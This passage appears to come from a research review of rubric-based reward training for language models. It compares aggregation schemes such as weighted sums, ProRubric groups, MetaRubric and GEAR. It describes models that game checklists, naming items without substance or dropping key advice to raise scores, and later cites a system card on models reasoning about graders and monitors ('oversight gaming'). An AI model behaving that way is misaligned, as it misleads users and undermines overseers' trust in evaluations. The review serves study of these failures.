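Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without lowering coverage. Each of the three runs with grouping scored higher on appropriateness than any of the three with the sum.

Length alone does not explain the loss. A lower length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only about a point.

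Better weights did not help either. The researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and gave no weight to formatting and duplicates, but only 13.5% of the criteria were critical. If all criteria started with equal weights, tripling would give the critical ones about 38% of the positive points, so a model could still earn most of its reward from other criteria.

For the model trained on the sum, a strong penalty for drifting from the original model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage fell to 28.4, so the model lost most of its gains from training. With the same penalty, ProRubric had the same coverage but an appropriateness of 53.6.

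### Why a sum favors easy criteria

Let pᵢ be the probability that an answer meets criterion i, and wᵢ the criterion's weight. If all weights are positive, the expected reward under a weighted sum changes with pᵢ at the rate

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = wᵢ / W

where W is the total weight. This rate is fixed. It does not depend on how hard the criterion is or on whether the rest of the answer is any good, so training can collect the easy criteria first.

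In a group whose criteria must all hold, the rate is

∂E[R]/∂pᵢ = (Wₖ / W) × (product of pⱼ for the other criteria in the group)

where Wₖ is the group's combined weight. The formula assumes that the criteria are independent. A criterion now pays in proportion to the chance that the rest of its group holds.

Suppose a checklist for answers about a feverish baby has two equally weighted criteria. The answer should say when the baby needs urgent care, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and mention fluids, which it does 50% of the time.

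| | Expected reward, weighted sum | Expected reward, one group |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Fluids rise to 90% | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Urgent care rises to 60% | 0.55 | 0.30 |

When the criteria are summed, both improvements add 0.20, so the reward doesn't favor the harder one. When they are grouped, better advice on urgent care still adds 0.20, but more mentions of fluids add only 0.08. Within a group, the reward rises fastest for the criterion that the model meets least often.

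However, large groups can give a model little to learn from. If a group has ten criteria and the model independently meets each half the time, nearly every answer fails. Meeting any one criterion earns the group's share of the reward only if the other nine are also met, which happens 0.5⁹, or 0.2%, of the time. In the variant that put the whole checklist into a single group, all the sampled answers to a prompt received the same reward about two thirds of the time, so the model could learn nothing from them.

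The researchers also tested the incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how each reward changed on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3. Removing the key recommendation lowered the weighted sum by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A model could therefore drop its main advice, name another item and still get a higher weighted sum.

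Grouping did not fix the second problem. Removing the key recommendation lowered the grouped reward by 0.8 points and the ProRubric reward by 2.2. Grouping seems to help mainly because it stops rewarding isolated mentions.

### How far the result goes

Every reward in the table lowered the model's appropriateness score. Group scores are still added together, so a model can make up for failing one group by satisfying others, and it still gains by writing more. By contrast, training the same model to imitate sample answers that had scored well on rubrics raised appropriateness to 66.3, with about the same coverage as ProRubric. So rubric scores can help select examples even when training directly on their sum does harm. However, imitation lowered the model's score on a medical exam from 65.2 to 59.5.

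Strictness does not seem to be essential, since partial credit within groups and a single holistic score worked as well as strict grouping. In all of the successful rewards, the judge considers several criteria together. The experiment therefore changed the judge's task along with the formula, because under grouping the judge read a set of criteria and returned one verdict. Multiplying separate verdicts on the same criteria would show how much of the benefit comes from the aggregation rule alone.

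The measured drop in appropriateness depends on the evaluator. The main evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, measured a drop of 28.1 points after training on the weighted sum, while a model from the training judge's family measured a drop of 8.2. A third evaluator, GPT-5.6-luna, scored the model at 33.7 before training, 14.4 after training on the sum and 22.4 after training on grouped criteria. All three measured a drop with the sum and a smaller one with grouped criteria.

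The pattern also varies by subject. To compare four subjects, the researchers used general criteria, such as whether an answer addresses the main request first and avoids unnecessary material.

| Subject | Before training | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

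On science tasks, changing the aggregation without rewriting the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric recovered an average of 7.5, so the wording of the criteria mattered more than the aggregation. On writing tasks, the weighted sum improved the answers, and the researchers do not know why.

### Too few criteria for what to avoid

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) had already found a similar reversal in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, but they attribute it to what rubrics leave out. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical checklists, with a capable model as the judge, then had three stronger models compare its answers before and after training. Those models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

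The judges without a rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7. Completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. As training continued, the answers made more factual claims, including more false ones. Rewarding a model for covering the right topics can therefore make it less truthful.

Of the rubric weight, 90.2% rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on whether claims were correct or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could mislead or ramble. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second.

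Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational and that they trained each setup only once. They did not add the missing criteria and retrain, but *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* includes an experiment close to that. Its researchers added one criterion to every checklist, asking the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user:

| Reward | Appropriateness without the added criterion | With it |
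|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion helped the weighted sum about as much as grouping did, and combining it with a different aggregation helped more than either change alone. The two explanations are therefore compatible. However, the added criterion measures nearly the same thing as the physician criteria in the test, so part of the gain may come from training on something close to the test.

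### Credit for things the answer never says

Even a good checklist fails if the judge marks criteria as met when they are not. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with a weaker judge, GPT-4o-mini. The stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of the credit that the medical model newly earned between checkpoints at first, and 65% by the end. With the more capable judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

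In about a third of the mistaken awards, the answer met only some of a criterion's several requirements. Strict grouping carries the same risk because the judge must confirm many requirements at once, and may still give a partial answer full credit even when the rule is all-or-nothing.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) study a more extreme error they call vacuous credit, where the judge awards points for information or an action that is missing from the answer. In their example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The checklist includes asking where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ by region, and the judge counts this as asking.

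To measure how common such errors are, they took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had accepted before the edit, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 removed only generic statements and kept the required content, the two judges gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. Removing the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points more than removing generic statements for GPT-4o-mini, and by 25 points more for GPT-5.4-mini.

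Their remedy, also called MetaRubric, has the judge give three scores from 0 to 1 for each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports that content. The credit is

credit = min(satisfaction, presence, support)

If a criterion's three checks score 0.9, 0 and 0.8, taking the minimum gives the criterion 0, whereas averaging gives it 0.57. The minimum works like all-or-nothing grading in that a high score on one check cannot make up for a low score on another, but it still allows partial credit.

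MetaRubric also rewrites unclear criteria and changes their weights during training, and it rewards answers that let another model recover the relevant facts. Compared with ordinary training on a fixed checklist, it raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6.0 to 20.4 points across three models. On HealthBench's hardest questions, the gains were 2.5 to 3.2 points.

These gains are weak evidence about the effect of the minimum rule by itself. Removing the evidence checks lowered Qwen3-4B's score on the HealthBench questions by only 1.2 points. Other training algorithms also scored within 2 points of MetaRubric on PubMedQA, and Fan and Yoon ran each setup only once.

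### Changing the checklist at every step

Varying which criteria count during training can also make shortcuts less reliable. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random part of each checklist at every training step. All answers to the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. The reward is still a weighted sum, but a phrase that satisfies one generic criterion, such as "well organized", no longer earns credit every time.

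A cheap judge set the reward during training, and a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much also scored the outputs. In the ordinary medical run with Qwen3-8B, both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%.

Removing about half the criteria slowed this decline. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model on test questions from outside the training data:

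| | Best score during training | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full checklist | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half removed | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full checklist | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half removed | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout hardly changed the best score in medicine and raised it modestly in science. It helped mainly later in training, when the model would otherwise have become worse. Stopping the ordinary science run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout to step 600. But the training judge's score doesn't show when the peak has passed, so a developer would need to pay for a better judge to detect it.

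Duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, the requirement disappears only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore tried removing similar criteria together, which raises the chance to 50%. This gave better results in both subjects at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished the sampled answers made results worse. In medicine, the late score fell to 27.0%, below the score with no change.

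### When one criterion depends on another

Some criteria make sense only if others hold. Credit for using evidence, for example, should depend on whether the facts are right. A weighted sum gives the credit anyway, which Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call false credit propagation. Their method, GEAR, maps these dependencies before training and reduces the credit for a criterion when the one it depends on probably fails. With a single dependency, the adjusted score is

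q = p × (r + (1 − r) × λ)

where p is the judge's score for the criterion, r is the score for the one it depends on, and λ is the share of credit that remains if that one fails. They set λ to 0.6 for weak dependencies, 0.2 for strong ones, and 0 when the criterion would not even apply.

Suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for using evidence but 0.1 for getting the facts right, and the evidence score depends strongly on the facts score. The evidence score then falls to 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.25. A weighted sum would leave it at 0.9, and a strict gate would reduce it to 0.

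They trained two models with each rule and averaged their scores over medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Strict gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict gate did worse than the sum, unlike the strict groups in the ProRubric experiment. Lv and colleagues suspect that the gate removes deserved credit when the judge makes a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejects one criterion, the response can also lose the points for every criterion that depends on it.

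About half of GEAR's gain over the weighted sum came from wording that told the judge about the dependencies. Writing these dependencies into the criteria while keeping the weighted sum raised the average over both models from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

In a blind comparison, people preferred the GEAR-trained model's answers over answers from the model trained on the sum in 72.9% of non-tied pairs. However, they judged how well the answers fit the rubric, not whether experts would consider them correct. The benchmark scores are also rubric scores, like the coverage score that rose in the ProRubric experiment while appropriateness collapsed. The study therefore doesn't show whether GEAR prevents that collapse.

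### Reasoning about the grader

A model can learn to exploit a checklist without reasoning about the grader. In the ProRubric experiment, Qwen3-4B answered without written reasoning, and training reinforced whatever scored well. More capable models sometimes reason about how they will be graded.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports on "verbalized metagaming," in which a model's written reasoning considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. If the model then acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test, OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming." Astra showed more of this behavior than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in some cases and less in others. Metagaming also increased slightly during training, by an amount that varied with the training data.

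OpenAI used another model to find these cases in Astra's reasoning. This method can't prove that a thought about the grader caused what Astra did next, and it misses anything Astra didn't write down. The card also doesn't connect the behavior to checklists or to any particular aggregation rule.

OpenAI suggests treating tests in which a model reasons about the grader much like tests the model saw during training, because good behavior in them may not carry over to ordinary use. In an honesty test, for example, a model might admit a mistake only because it expects the grader to look for one.
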